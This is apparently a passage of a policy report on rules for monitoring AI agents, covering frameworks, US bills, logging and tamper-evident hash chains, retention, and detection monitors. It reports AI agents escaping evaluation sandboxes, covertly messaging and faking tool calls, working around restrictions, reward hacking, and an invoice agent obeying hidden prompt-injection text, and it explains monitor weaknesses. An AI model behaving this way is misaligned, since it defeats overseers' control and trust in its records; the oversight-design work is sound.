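Singapore avoided the problem of classification by writing guidance for every organization that deploys agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organizations limit an agent's tools and permissions before they deploy it, make named people accountable for it, test it, introduce it gradually and monitor it continuously. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that an organization can distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's.

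Compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organizations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. That makes a wide scope much easier to justify, since a bakery that ignores the advice breaks no law. The framework also discusses how to divide responsibility among model developers, agent vendors, tool makers and deployers, but it leaves much of that division to contracts. A large bank can negotiate for access to its vendor's records, while a bakery will have to accept the standard terms.

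Financial supervisors start with the duties firms already have. FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that agents may act without a person checking their work, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or take a series of steps that is hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, how to track their actions and decisions, and where to require a person's involvement.

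The FINRA report created no new rules, but brokers already have to supervise their business, and FINRA considers that duty to apply whatever technology they use. A broker therefore can't avoid the duty by buying an agent from someone else.

Other supervisors have taken similar positions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which financial institutions would identify where they use AI, including agents, and keep an inventory. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said it will rely on its existing rules rather than write separate ones for AI. Those rules make senior managers accountable for their part of the business. Under the EU AI Act, a bank meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with the internal governance rules in financial law.

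This approach works where a supervisor already knows its firms and visits them. No comparable authority inspects how furniture makers pay their bills.

### Two proposals in the US Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the US proposal closest to a general duty to monitor agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on September 9, 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards on four subjects, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026):

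- keeping a continuous inventory of every AI agent on an organization's systems
- verifying who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitoring agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behavior outside approved limits
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any time

The standards should also cover tamper-proof logs and ways to evaluate an agent's security and reliability, as Sabin (2026) reported in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards.

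Most organizations could ignore the finished standards, but federal agencies and their contractors are the exception. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require both to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin says it would only push contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new work. The difference could determine whether thousands of companies must comply or only have an incentive to. Even the milder version might have wide effects, because a software vendor that changes its product for government customers will often sell the same version to everyone else.

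Private companies would not have to follow the bill's standards, although Gottheimer compared the bill to putting "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The bill is better seen as a way to make monitoring cheaper and more uniform before anyone makes it compulsory. Setting a standard early helps vendors design products that meet it, and a shortage of vendors is one reason the grid rule is taking so long.

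The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, the internet companies GoDaddy and Infoblox, and two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The companies stand to gain from the bill. Infoblox, for example, praised it for promoting ways to find agents through the domain name system, the internet's address book, and sells services for managing and securing that system. Its technical argument, that an open standard is better than tying agencies to one vendor's platform, may still be correct.

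The usual objection is that such rules slow innovation. Lawler anticipated this, saying that the bill was not meant to stop AI and that a pause on building data centers would do nothing to "inventory the agents already on a hospital network." Sabin reports that US officials were meanwhile urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. Critics who want stricter rules could say that voluntary standards will mostly attract organizations that are already careful.

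Sabin noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. If the Stop Rogue AI Act hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, a proposal to vet the companies that sell agents, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would certify independent bodies to check vendors' products for privacy, security and loyalty to the user, and would keep a public register of those that passed. Vendors would have to link each agent to the identity of the person it works for, and let that person grant or withdraw permission.

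The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) is mainly about competition. It would require platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers to let users bring their own choice of agent. In return, websites are supposed to get a clear sign that an agent has valid authorization. This sign would help an outsider such as the timber supplier, which now sees only a login, but the supplier's portal would fall far below the threshold.

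Vetting a vendor is closer to pre-release testing than to runtime monitoring. A certified invoice agent could still follow instructions hidden in white text on an invoice. The FTC could remove a vendor from the register after complaints, but it couldn't stop platforms from dealing with that vendor.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

Gottheimer's office says agents can enter an organization without its knowledge when employees start them, vendors bring them in, or purchased software includes them.

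All three could happen at the furniture maker within a month. A designer connects an agent to a work mailbox to sort customers' questions. The delivery company starts using an agent to check the warehouse schedule, and the agent logs in with the same password the company's staff used. An update to the accounting software adds an assistant that can edit supplier records, and the vendor switches it on by default.

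No single search would find all of these agents. The mail system's list of connected apps would show the designer's agent, unless the designer had given it the password. Network traffic might reveal an employee's computer contacting an AI company, but the accounting assistant runs on the vendor's computers and produces no such traffic. The delivery company's agent looks like a person logging in. To learn about the last two, the furniture maker has to ask the vendor and the delivery company, or they have to tell it.

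Surveys suggest the gap is large, but most come from companies that sell products to close it. Gravitee, which makes software for managing AI agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. On average, respondents said their organizations actively monitored or secured about 47% of their agents. Only about 14% said all their agents had gone into use with full approval from security and IT staff.

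Gravitee benefits if these numbers alarm its customers, and "monitored or secured" is very vague. But respondents can't count agents they have never heard of, so the true share could be lower than 47%. The survey is decent evidence that many companies lack control over their agents, but a drafter shouldn't use its percentages to estimate costs or set targets.

Even a company that knows about all of its agents has to decide how to count them. One agent may start 20 others and shut them down a few minutes later, so a list of running agents would quickly go out of date. Counting permissions is more practical. The furniture maker could list each login or key that an agent can use, what it gives access to and which employee is responsible for it. Short-lived agents that share a key would appear as one entry, and their traces can show how many there were.

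A rule should give vendors part of the work of finding agents. It could require them to tell customers when a product contains an agent, list the agent's powers and leave it off until the customer turns it on. It could then require deployers to search for any other agents at set intervals. The rule should penalize deployers for failing to search or failing to act on what they find. If finding an unlisted agent counted as a violation, they would have a reason not to look very hard.

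### Three hard cases

The choice of scope matters most for organizations that differ from the usual case of a company buying a product from a large provider. The table shows what each rule would mean for a hospital, a very small firm and an AI laboratory.

| Scope rule | Hospital using a vendor's agent | Ten-person firm running an open-weight model | Laboratory using an unreleased model internally |
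|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on providers | The vendor monitors, with a partial view | No one monitors, unless the firm itself counts as a provider | The laboratory monitors only if the duty starts before release |
| Duty on deployers | The hospital monitors | The firm monitors | The laboratory monitors |
| Duty on cloud hosts | The host monitors what runs on its service | No one monitors if the firm owns its computers | No one monitors if the laboratory owns its computers |
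| Duty on critical infrastructure | The hospital monitors if the rule includes health care | No duty | No duty, unless the rule lists AI laboratories |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the agent's purpose | A duty only for high-risk uses | Usually no duty |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary for a private hospital | Voluntary, with pressure if it wants federal contracts | Voluntary, with pressure if it wants federal contracts |

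Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters, book appointments and order blood tests. The agent overlooks the word "urgent" in one letter and books the patient for three months later. To the vendor, this looks like any of thousands of ordinary bookings. The hospital can notice the mistake because it knows how soon urgent patients should be seen, and it can correct the date before the delay harms the patient.

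The hospital should therefore have the duty to monitor the agent, and the vendor should have to provide the trace and an easy way to suspend the agent. A small hospital could pay the vendor to read the alerts, but someone on the hospital's staff should have the power to act on them. US health privacy rules already require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, so the duty would not be entirely new there.

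Under the EU AI Act, this hospital would have no duty to monitor an agent that only handles bookings and routine orders, because those uses aren't on the list. The patient with the urgent letter might reasonably question that exemption. The duty would apply from December 2027 if the agent decided which emergency patients to treat first, and from August 2028 if it were part of a medical device needing outside approval.

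A ten-person firm that sells bicycle parts online uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The firm downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs the agent on a computer in its office. The developer can't see the agent and there is no cloud host, so only the firm can monitor it.

A full monitoring duty would be out of proportion for a bicycle shop whose agent issues €40 refunds. But exempting every small firm would be a mistake, because ten people with agents can now run a payment service or manage the computer systems of a hundred other companies. The duty should depend on what the agent can do. The bicycle shop would only need to keep a log and set limits that the agent can't change, such as €100 per refund and €500 a day, with a person approving anything larger. If the shop gave the agent control of customers' bank accounts, it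 should have to arrange proper monitoring, whatever its size.

EU law reaches a similar result in a different way. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so the firm has no monitoring duty. If the firm built an agent to rank job applicants, the firm would probably be both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The open-source exemption would not apply, since it doesn't cover high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments let small companies simplify their technical documentation but did not remove the duties to log and monitor.

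**The laboratory.** A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this case, and the EU AI Act mostly doesn't either. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Using the model to pay the laboratory's bills could count as putting it into service, but that is not a high-risk use under the Act. A US laboratory's internal work generally falls outside EU law unless the output is used in the EU.

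The laboratories with the most capable models can afford to monitor them and already have the necessary skills. Laboratories can still object that monitoring slows research and creates records that competitors and spies would want to steal. The risk of theft is a reason to protect the records well.

The strongest evidence for including agents that developers run internally comes from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal security evaluations. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents communicated through an internal store for software files, which ran on JFrog's own product, Artifactory. No customer was using these agents, and only OpenAI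 could have monitored their messages.

The laboratory should have the same monitoring duty as a deployer from the moment it gives a model tools on a networked computer. Test environments believed to be sealed should not be exempt, because they may not be sealed. OpenAI had meant its environment to be sealed, and the evaluators in Anthropic's four incidents thought theirs had no internet access.

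## Writing the logging requirement

A monitor can only read what someone has recorded, so a rule has to specify what the responsible organization must log. A good standard is that an outsider who has never seen the agent could work out from the log what the agent did, on whose authority and with what information. The outsider might be an inspector, an insurer or the timber supplier's lawyer.

### A sample record of one payment

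The fictional record below describes the stolen payment at the furniture maker. The agent has already obeyed the white text and changed the timber supplier's bank details, and it is now sending €14,200 to the thief. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text or file, and it changes if anyone alters the original.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Task 1182, event 7 |
| Time | November 17, 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
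| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2 |
| Model | Requested: Model M. Used: Model M, build of October 1 |
| Delegated by | A. Keller, accounts clerk: "Pay last week's invoices if each matches an order and is under €20,000" |
| Parent agent | None |
| Permissions | Read invoices, edit supplier records, send payments under €20,000 |
| Inputs | Invoice 8841 (fingerprint 5e1b), supplier record as of 10:41:52, full text sent to the model (fingerprint 90cf) |
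| Tool call | Create payment: timber supplier, account ending 4471, €14,200.00, reference 8841 |
| Automatic check | Allowed under payment rule 12 |
| Human approval | None required |
| Result | Bank accepted the order, reference B-77120 |
| Previous record | Fingerprint c83d |
| This record | Fingerprint 17fa, signed by the recording software |

This record looks fine on its own. The amount is within the limit, the supplier is real, and the account matches the supplier's file. The explanation is in event 6, which changed that file 15 seconds earlier, and in the text of the invoice. An outsider therefore needs the whole linked trace and a copy of what the agent read.

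A rule could require the deployer to record, for every tool call, which agent and model acted, who delegated the task, what the agent had permission to do, what it read, what it requested, who or what allowed or refused the request, what happened, and when. The rule should also cover tool calls that only read something, because the white text arrived in an ordinary download.

Kainan and Hershman's design for such records requires the name and version of the software around the model but makes identifying the model optional. A rule should require the record to identify the model actually used, because if a provider later finds a fault in one build, its customers need to know which payments to recheck.

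*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) records refusals as well as permissions. This is worth copying, because an agent that tries 30 forbidden transfers before one goes through would look well behaved in a log that records only successes.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for such evidence, uses separate records for the decision to allow an action, the delivery of the instruction, its execution and its effect. In the sample, the bank's acceptance shows only that it received the order. The furniture maker should add another record when the payment appears on its bank statement, and note that the information came from the bank rather than the agent.

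Abak's format records which policy was behind each decision but doesn't require a copy of the policy. If the furniture maker lowered its limit to €10,000 in December, an inspector who later looked up payment rule 12 might wrongly conclude that the agent had broken it in November. Deployers should keep old versions of their rules and of the agent's standing instructions.

The model's chain of thought is useful, and Kainan and Hershman include it in their logs, but it is harder to require because some providers give customers only a summary of it or nothing at all. A rule can require deployers to keep whatever reasoning they receive. They should still have to record the other fields, since the reasoning is the model's own account of what it did.

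### Logs that exist but don't answer the question

A deployer can have a large log that omits who authorized an action. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how often a simple check would miss such gaps. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight kinds of record, such as traces and policy logs, and eight ways of degrading them. For each case, a scoring method must determine whether the records establish facts such as who acted, under what authority and on what basis.

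| Scoring method | Cases in which it credited the records with too much |
|---|---|
| Accept the records if a trace exists | 75% |
| Accept the records if they follow a set format | 75% |
| Accept the records if a ledger exists | 50% |
| Check each fact separately | 0% |

Checking each fact separately had an average accuracy of only 56.25%, but none of its mistakes came from crediting a record with too much.

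The 75% figure comes from cases Solozobov built, so it doesn't estimate how many real logs are inadequate. Solozobov also derived the correct answers from how the cases were built and designed the method that did best. Anyone who removes only the authorization from a trace knows in advance that a check for whether a trace exists will accept it. The benchmark is better seen as a precise demonstration of how an inspector can go wrong. If a rule requires only that deployers "maintain logs", an inspector has little reason to check more than whether the logs exist.

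Solozobov also looked at eight areas of agent technology, including permission controls and tools for tracking changes in behavior, and found no product that kept all the records needed to reconstruct a decision. Solozobov suggests this is because customers can see a permission screen when they buy a product, but learn whether its records are adequate only after something goes wrong. The survey was not systematic, but the explanation is plausible and supports a legal minimum, since buyers are unlikely to demand good records on their own.

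### The standards are not ready

A drafter would normally refer to a technical standard rather than list the fields to be logged. As of late 2026, none of the obvious candidates covers everything the rule would need.

| Standard | What it would provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | General requirements for logging in AI systems | Final draft as of September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | European requirements that support the AI Act | Draft as of September 2026, after a consultation that ended in July |
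| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Common names for the contents of traces | In use, but officially still in development as of 2025 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary US guidelines and standards | Comments collected by March 2026, no finished logging standard |

Members of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, voted on an earlier draft of the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, that draft requires logs to record errors, how the system handled them, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. It sets no fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure.

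The draft seems designed mainly for systems that answer requests. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German standards body's table of contents for the draft, lists events that should trigger logging, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their results, and drift in the model's behavior. The list has no separate entry for a tool call or for one agent handing work to another. A deployer could log only the clerk's request and the final answer, "invoices paid", and argue that it had covered the listed events.

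According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. Following the finished European standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume it had met the corresponding legal requirement. That would be valuable because Article 12 of the Act requires automatic logging but specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification.

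National standards bodies consulted on the European draft from May 28 to July 27, 2026, and StandICT.eu's catalog entry *AI trustworthiness framework* still listed it as a draft in September. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the first AI Act standard to gain official recognition, in October, covered quality management rather than logging. In November the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

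OpenTelemetry, by contrast, is free software that companies already use to track what happens inside their systems. It divides a task into spans, each covering one unit of work such as a model call or a database search, and links them into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI give the same piece of information the same name in every product, so one monitor can read traces from several vendors. But as of 2025, the conventions' default was not to record prompts and outputs unless the customer switched that on. A furniture maker that kept the default might have a trace showing the theft but not the white text that caused it.

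Common names also don't make a log trustworthy. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial product built on OpenTelemetry. They point out that raw operating data often lacks structure and durability, and that it contains no proof that it is unaltered. They have a product to sell, but the point is correct. OpenTelemetry defines how to describe an event, so a rule still has to specify which events to keep, for how long and how to protect them.

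In January 2026, CAISI, a center within the US agency NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor their access. The answers would inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a paper for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reviews more than 80 substantive comments. Many respondents considered continuous monitoring essential but immature. The nonprofit Partnership on AI, the log-analysis company Splunk and Georgetown University's research center CSET described logging standards as underdeveloped.

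The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing security frameworks rather than create a new one. That would be quicker, but those frameworks are mostly designed to deal with intruders. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm, as the invoice agent did.

Wallsten and Lam also warn that a voluntary NIST standard may become mandatory in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to treat such standards as the measure of reasonable care. If the chosen design matches one company's product, that company's competitors will have to adapt. A drafter can reduce that risk by putting the short list of required facts in the rule and allowing any format that includes them. The regulator could recognize particular standards later.

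### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if the agent, an intruder or a manager hiding a mistake can edit it undetected. A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect later changes and deletions. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each record includes a short code computed from the record before it.

The fingerprints come from a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same code. The codes below are shortened to four characters.

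| Event | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read invoice 8841 | 2b90 | a41e |
| 6 | Change supplier's account to 4471 | a41e | c83d |
| 7 | Pay €14,200 to account 4471 | c83d | 17fa |
| 8 | Mark invoice as paid | 17fa | e602 |

Suppose the thief wants to hide the change of account:

1. The thief edits event 6 so that it appears to confirm the supplier's old account.
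2. An inspector recalculates the fingerprint of event 6 and gets 09b2 instead of c83d.
3. Event 7 still contains c83d, so the inspector knows that someone altered event 6 after the software recorded event 7.
4. To avoid this, the thief also has to replace the fingerprint stored in event 7. That changes event 7's own fingerprint, so the thief has to rewrite event 8 and every later record as well.

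A thief who controls the entire log can do all of that with a short program. Abak notes that an attacker can fabricate a new chain that is consistent. A hash chain therefore needs two more protections. The recording software can sign each record with a secret key that the agent can't reach, so a thief can't produce valid replacements. The deployer can also regularly send the latest fingerprint to an independent witness, such as its auditor. If the auditor received e602 at 10:43, the furniture maker can't later present a log in which event 8 has a different fingerprint.

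The witness also makes it possible to detect records deleted from the end of the chain. If someone deletes events 7 and 8, events 1 to 6 still form a valid chain, and only the auditor's copy of the later fingerprint shows that records are missing. Records added after the last copy can still be deleted without detection, so hourly copies would leave plenty of time to steal money and delete the evidence. A copy every minute would be much safer, and a year of them would take up only about 17 MB.

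Logging also appears to slow agents only slightly. Rhodes and Kang found that their system, which checks permissions as well as chaining records, added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4% to a batch of simultaneous ones. It rejected the altered records and unauthorized shortcuts they tried. They tested their own company's prototype on a single machine, so a large deployment might be slower. But even several times that delay would be trivial compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

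A rule should require tamper evidence without naming SHA-256 or any other algorithm, since cryptographers may find weaknesses in it.

### What the chain can't prove

An intact hash chain doesn't show that the software recorded every event. If the invoice agent has its own copy of the bank password, it can log in directly and send money without creating a record. The chain will have no gap because the payment was never added to it.

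Rhodes and Kang's security proof assumes that the log is complete, which they say depends on how a company sets up its systems rather than on cryptography. They propose that only one component hold the credentials needed to change anything, and that the system record each action before that component carries it out. At the furniture maker, the payment software would hold the bank password and the agent could only send it requests. A rule could practically require this, at least for agents whose powers bring them under it.

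A company can also compare its agent's log with records kept by others. If the bank statement shows 42 payments and the log shows 41, someone should look for the missing payment. This works well for payments and emails, which leave a record elsewhere, but less well when an agent reads a confidential file on the company's own computer.

A chain also does not show that a record is true. Software that wrongly records "approved by A. Keller" will give that entry a valid fingerprint and signature. Abak and Kainan and Hershman all say that, in their own designs, a signature can establish who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a company with a valid key can sign a false report.

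The source of each entry therefore matters as much as its protection. The log should take the result of a payment from the payment software, never from the model's statement that it paid, because models can fake tool calls, as OpenAI's transcripts show. Likewise, the log should take an approval from the system where the clerk clicked "approve". A determined deployer can still falsify its records from the start, but a witness makes it much harder to falsify them after an incident.

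### When one agent hands work to another

Records are much harder to use when a task passes between companies. Suppose the furniture maker's agent asks an accounting vendor's agent to settle an invoice, that agent asks a payment company's agent to transfer the money, and the transfer goes to the wrong account. The furniture maker's log contains the request, the vendor's contains the bank details, and the payment company's contains the transfer. Each company uses its own task number, format and retention period, and none has permission to read the others' logs.

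Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, identifies three ways accountability breaks down in such systems. The first is decision diffusion. In this case, one agent chose the invoice, another looked up the bank details and a third approved the transfer, so no single agent decided to pay that account. The second is evidence fragmentation, as the records are scattered across the three companies. The first two lead to the third, responsibility ambiguity, because each company can truthfully report that its agent did what another agent asked.

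Solozobov compared four types of decision system against six groups of facts that a good record should contain, such as the context of a decision and the logic behind it. A system that follows fixed rules supplied five of the six by design, while an agentic system fully supplied none. The comparison is based on analysis rather than tests of real products. Its result seems too harsh for a single agent inside one company, where a record like the sample above covers a good deal, but it is much more convincing for chains of agents.

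Each handover between companies makes a gap in the records more likely. If each of five companies has a usable record 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, an investigator will find all five records only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Most of the remedy is simple bookkeeping:

- The company that starts the task gives it an identifier, and every later agent passes it on.
- Each request includes the person or company it is for and the limits on what the next agent may do.
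- Both sides log the handover, because the sender's record doesn't prove that the receiver got the same instruction.
- Each company keeps its records for the same minimum period and supplies them to the others after an incident.

Abak's format adds a useful check by having both the company that authorizes an action and the company that carries it out record a fingerprint of it. If the vendor authorized a payment to one account and the payment company sent it to another, the fingerprints differ, and an investigator knows where to look.

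A deployer can't impose these terms on a company it has no contract with, so providers and vendors should have a direct duty to pass on identifiers and preserve their part of the record. The rule should not prescribe a particular protocol yet. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but say that practices for systems of several agents are still being researched.

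### How much to keep, and for how long

Companies may object that complete logs are too large to store. A deployer with 5,000 agents that each make 200 tool calls a day would log a million events daily. At 20 kB per event, roughly the length of a short report, the log would grow by 20 GB a day and reach 3.6 TB after 180 days.

The total rises sharply if the deployer also saves the context, meaning the complete text the software sends to the model before each action. At 400 kB per event, the context alone takes 72 TB over 180 days. The table compares several options, assuming that a summary takes 1 kB and that 5% of events belong to tasks in which an agent uses a risky power, such as moving money.

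| What the deployer keeps | 180 days | One year |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of each event | 0.2 TB | 0.4 TB |
| A 20 kB record of each event | 3.6 TB | 7.3 TB |
| The same, plus context for a random 1% | 4.3 TB | 8.8 TB |
| The same, plus context for the risky 5% | 7.2 TB | 14.6 TB |
| The same, plus context for every event | 75.6 TB | 153.3 TB |

Even the largest 180-day option is affordable for a company with 5,000 agents. At about $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage, 75.6 TB costs around $1,500 a month. Making the logs searchable can cost more than storing them, since a service that charges $0.50 per gigabyte received would add about $6,300 a month. A small firm would pay very little for storage, because one agent making 200 calls a day would produce about 1.5 GB of basic records in a year.

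Summaries save the most space but are poor evidence, because the person or program writing one has to decide what matters before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. The summary "Read invoice 8841 and updated supplier details" is accurate but leaves out the white text. Summaries can help a person find the right part of a log, but a rule should not accept them in place of the log.

If a deployer runs thousands of similar tasks, a random sample of 1% would show roughly how often its agents make a common mistake. But the sample would have a 99% chance of missing the context of any particular theft. Saving the context of risky tasks is much more useful to an investigator, provided the deployer saves the entire task. If the deployer saved only the payment step, it could lose the earlier step in which the agent read the invoice.

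Much of the context is also repetition, because each step resends all the earlier text. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 20 kB, the final context is 400 kB. Saving the full context at every step takes 4,200 kB, while saving each addition once takes 400 kB. The rule could require deployers to be able to rebuild the model's full input at any step, without making them save a complete copy each time. The log would have to include any summary that replaced earlier text, because later steps used the summary instead.

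The retention period should reflect how long harm can go unnoticed. The furniture maker discovered its loss after five weeks, so a 30-day log would no longer have covered the first theft. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident, longer than the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act. One year is a better default, and federal agencies must keep most of their security logs ready to search for that long. For the deployer with 5,000 agents, extending basic records from 180 days to a year adds only 3.7 TB. A deployer that receives an alert or a complaint should keep the related records until the investigation ends, even after the year is up.

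Longer retention leaves more sensitive material for someone to steal, so a deployer may want to delete documents and messages sooner than the rest of the log. It can delete them without breaking the hash chain if it stores them separately and puts only their fingerprints in the chain. After the deletion, an inspector can still confirm that the agent read a particular invoice if the timber supplier has kept an exact copy of the file.

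## Setting a detection requirement that monitors can meet

Besides requiring logs, a rule has to set a level of detection in terms of both recall, which is the share of harmful events that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that it flags. If the rule specified only recall, a monitor that flagged every payment would meet the requirement but be useless.

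### Fixed rules, baselines and AI readers

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. Looking up a customer in a database is harmless on its own, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be sending customer data out. Kaptein and colleagues point out that ordinary access control can't distinguish this sequence from the separate actions, because an agent with both permissions may use them in any order. They propose rules that take account of which agent is acting, what it has done so far in the task, what action it is about to take and the state of the organization. Such a rule could block outside email for the rest of any task in which the agent has read the customer database.

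A fixed rule is fast and cheap, and an inspector can check it by reading it. But it misses whatever its author didn't foresee, and this one would also stop an agent from sending a customer a copy of their own records. Kaptein and colleagues add that a restriction can lead an agent to take another path that nobody anticipated.

A statistical monitor learns what an agent usually does and flags departures from that baseline. Suppose a hospital's booking agent opens about 60 patient records a day, and one night it opens 6,000. The monitor would flag that even if nobody had thought to set a limit. But it would miss an urgent referral that the agent booked for three months later. An agent that misbehaved from its first day would also look normal, because the misbehavior would be part of the baseline.

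An AI model that reads traces could compare the referral letter with the booking and detect that the agent had ignored the word "urgent". It can assess situations that no rule covers and follow a task across many steps. OpenAI describes a monitor like this that reads a whole session rather than single actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. AI readers cost more than the other two kinds of monitor, give less consistent answers and can sometimes be misled by a plausible excuse. Capable agents may also evade any of the three kinds.

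Some developers have added a cheaper tool called a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it works rather than on text. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) a clear internal signal of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that such tools could have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators had to rely mostly on what the agents had written. But Henry also cites Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques for reading a model's internals struggle with large models doing long tasks as agents. Only the organization that runs the model can install a probe, so the furniture maker would have to ask its provider.

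No single kind of monitor is enough for an agent with broad powers. Chu argues that a defense at one layer of an agent, such as its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another, such as its memory. This claim is theoretical and concerns an idealized model, but the practical advice is sound. A company should establish which harms each monitor could detect before measuring how often it detects them.

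### What developers have measured

OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use is the largest case with public figures. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The model read everything the agent saw and did, including the chain of thought, and more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The monitoring found agents working around restrictions to finish a task, for example by trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage.

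IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of which came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest level of severity.

If the total was at least 10 million sessions, the false positive rate for moderate alerts was at most about 1 in 10,000, even if every one of those alerts was false. The alerts came at about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly.

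They provide much less evidence about recall. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. If there were 30 such reports, the rule of three would put recall above roughly 90% for problems of that kind. But employees report only the problems they notice, which are probably easier for a monitor to find too, and nobody knows how many problems both missed.

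The 99.9% figure refers only to coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how much agent activity OpenAI's monitoring covered. METR estimated that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic as of July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures could both be right, since they refer to different traffic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not monitored this way, although OpenAI says its newer system would have caught them. The company now describes its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra and similar models in internal use as universal.

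A rule that requires a percentage of coverage should specify what it is a percentage of. Otherwise a company could report 99.9% coverage by leaving out the agents that worry people most.

Monitors that look for misuse by people have been better measured. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested filters that stop a chatbot from helping users with weapons. Out of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. They run while the model writes its answer, so they add little delay.

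Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved to designs in which a probe screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic says its later version refuses only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind worked on requests for help with hacking, where harmless and harmful requests look more alike. Known attacks got past each method it tried more than 1% of the time.

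None of these results carries over directly to the invoice agent, because the filters screen for users who want something forbidden and the furniture maker's clerk made an ordinary request.

Reading long transcripts can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments. The spending comes to around $300 per transcript, but METR was reconstructing a complicated event and went over the material repeatedly.

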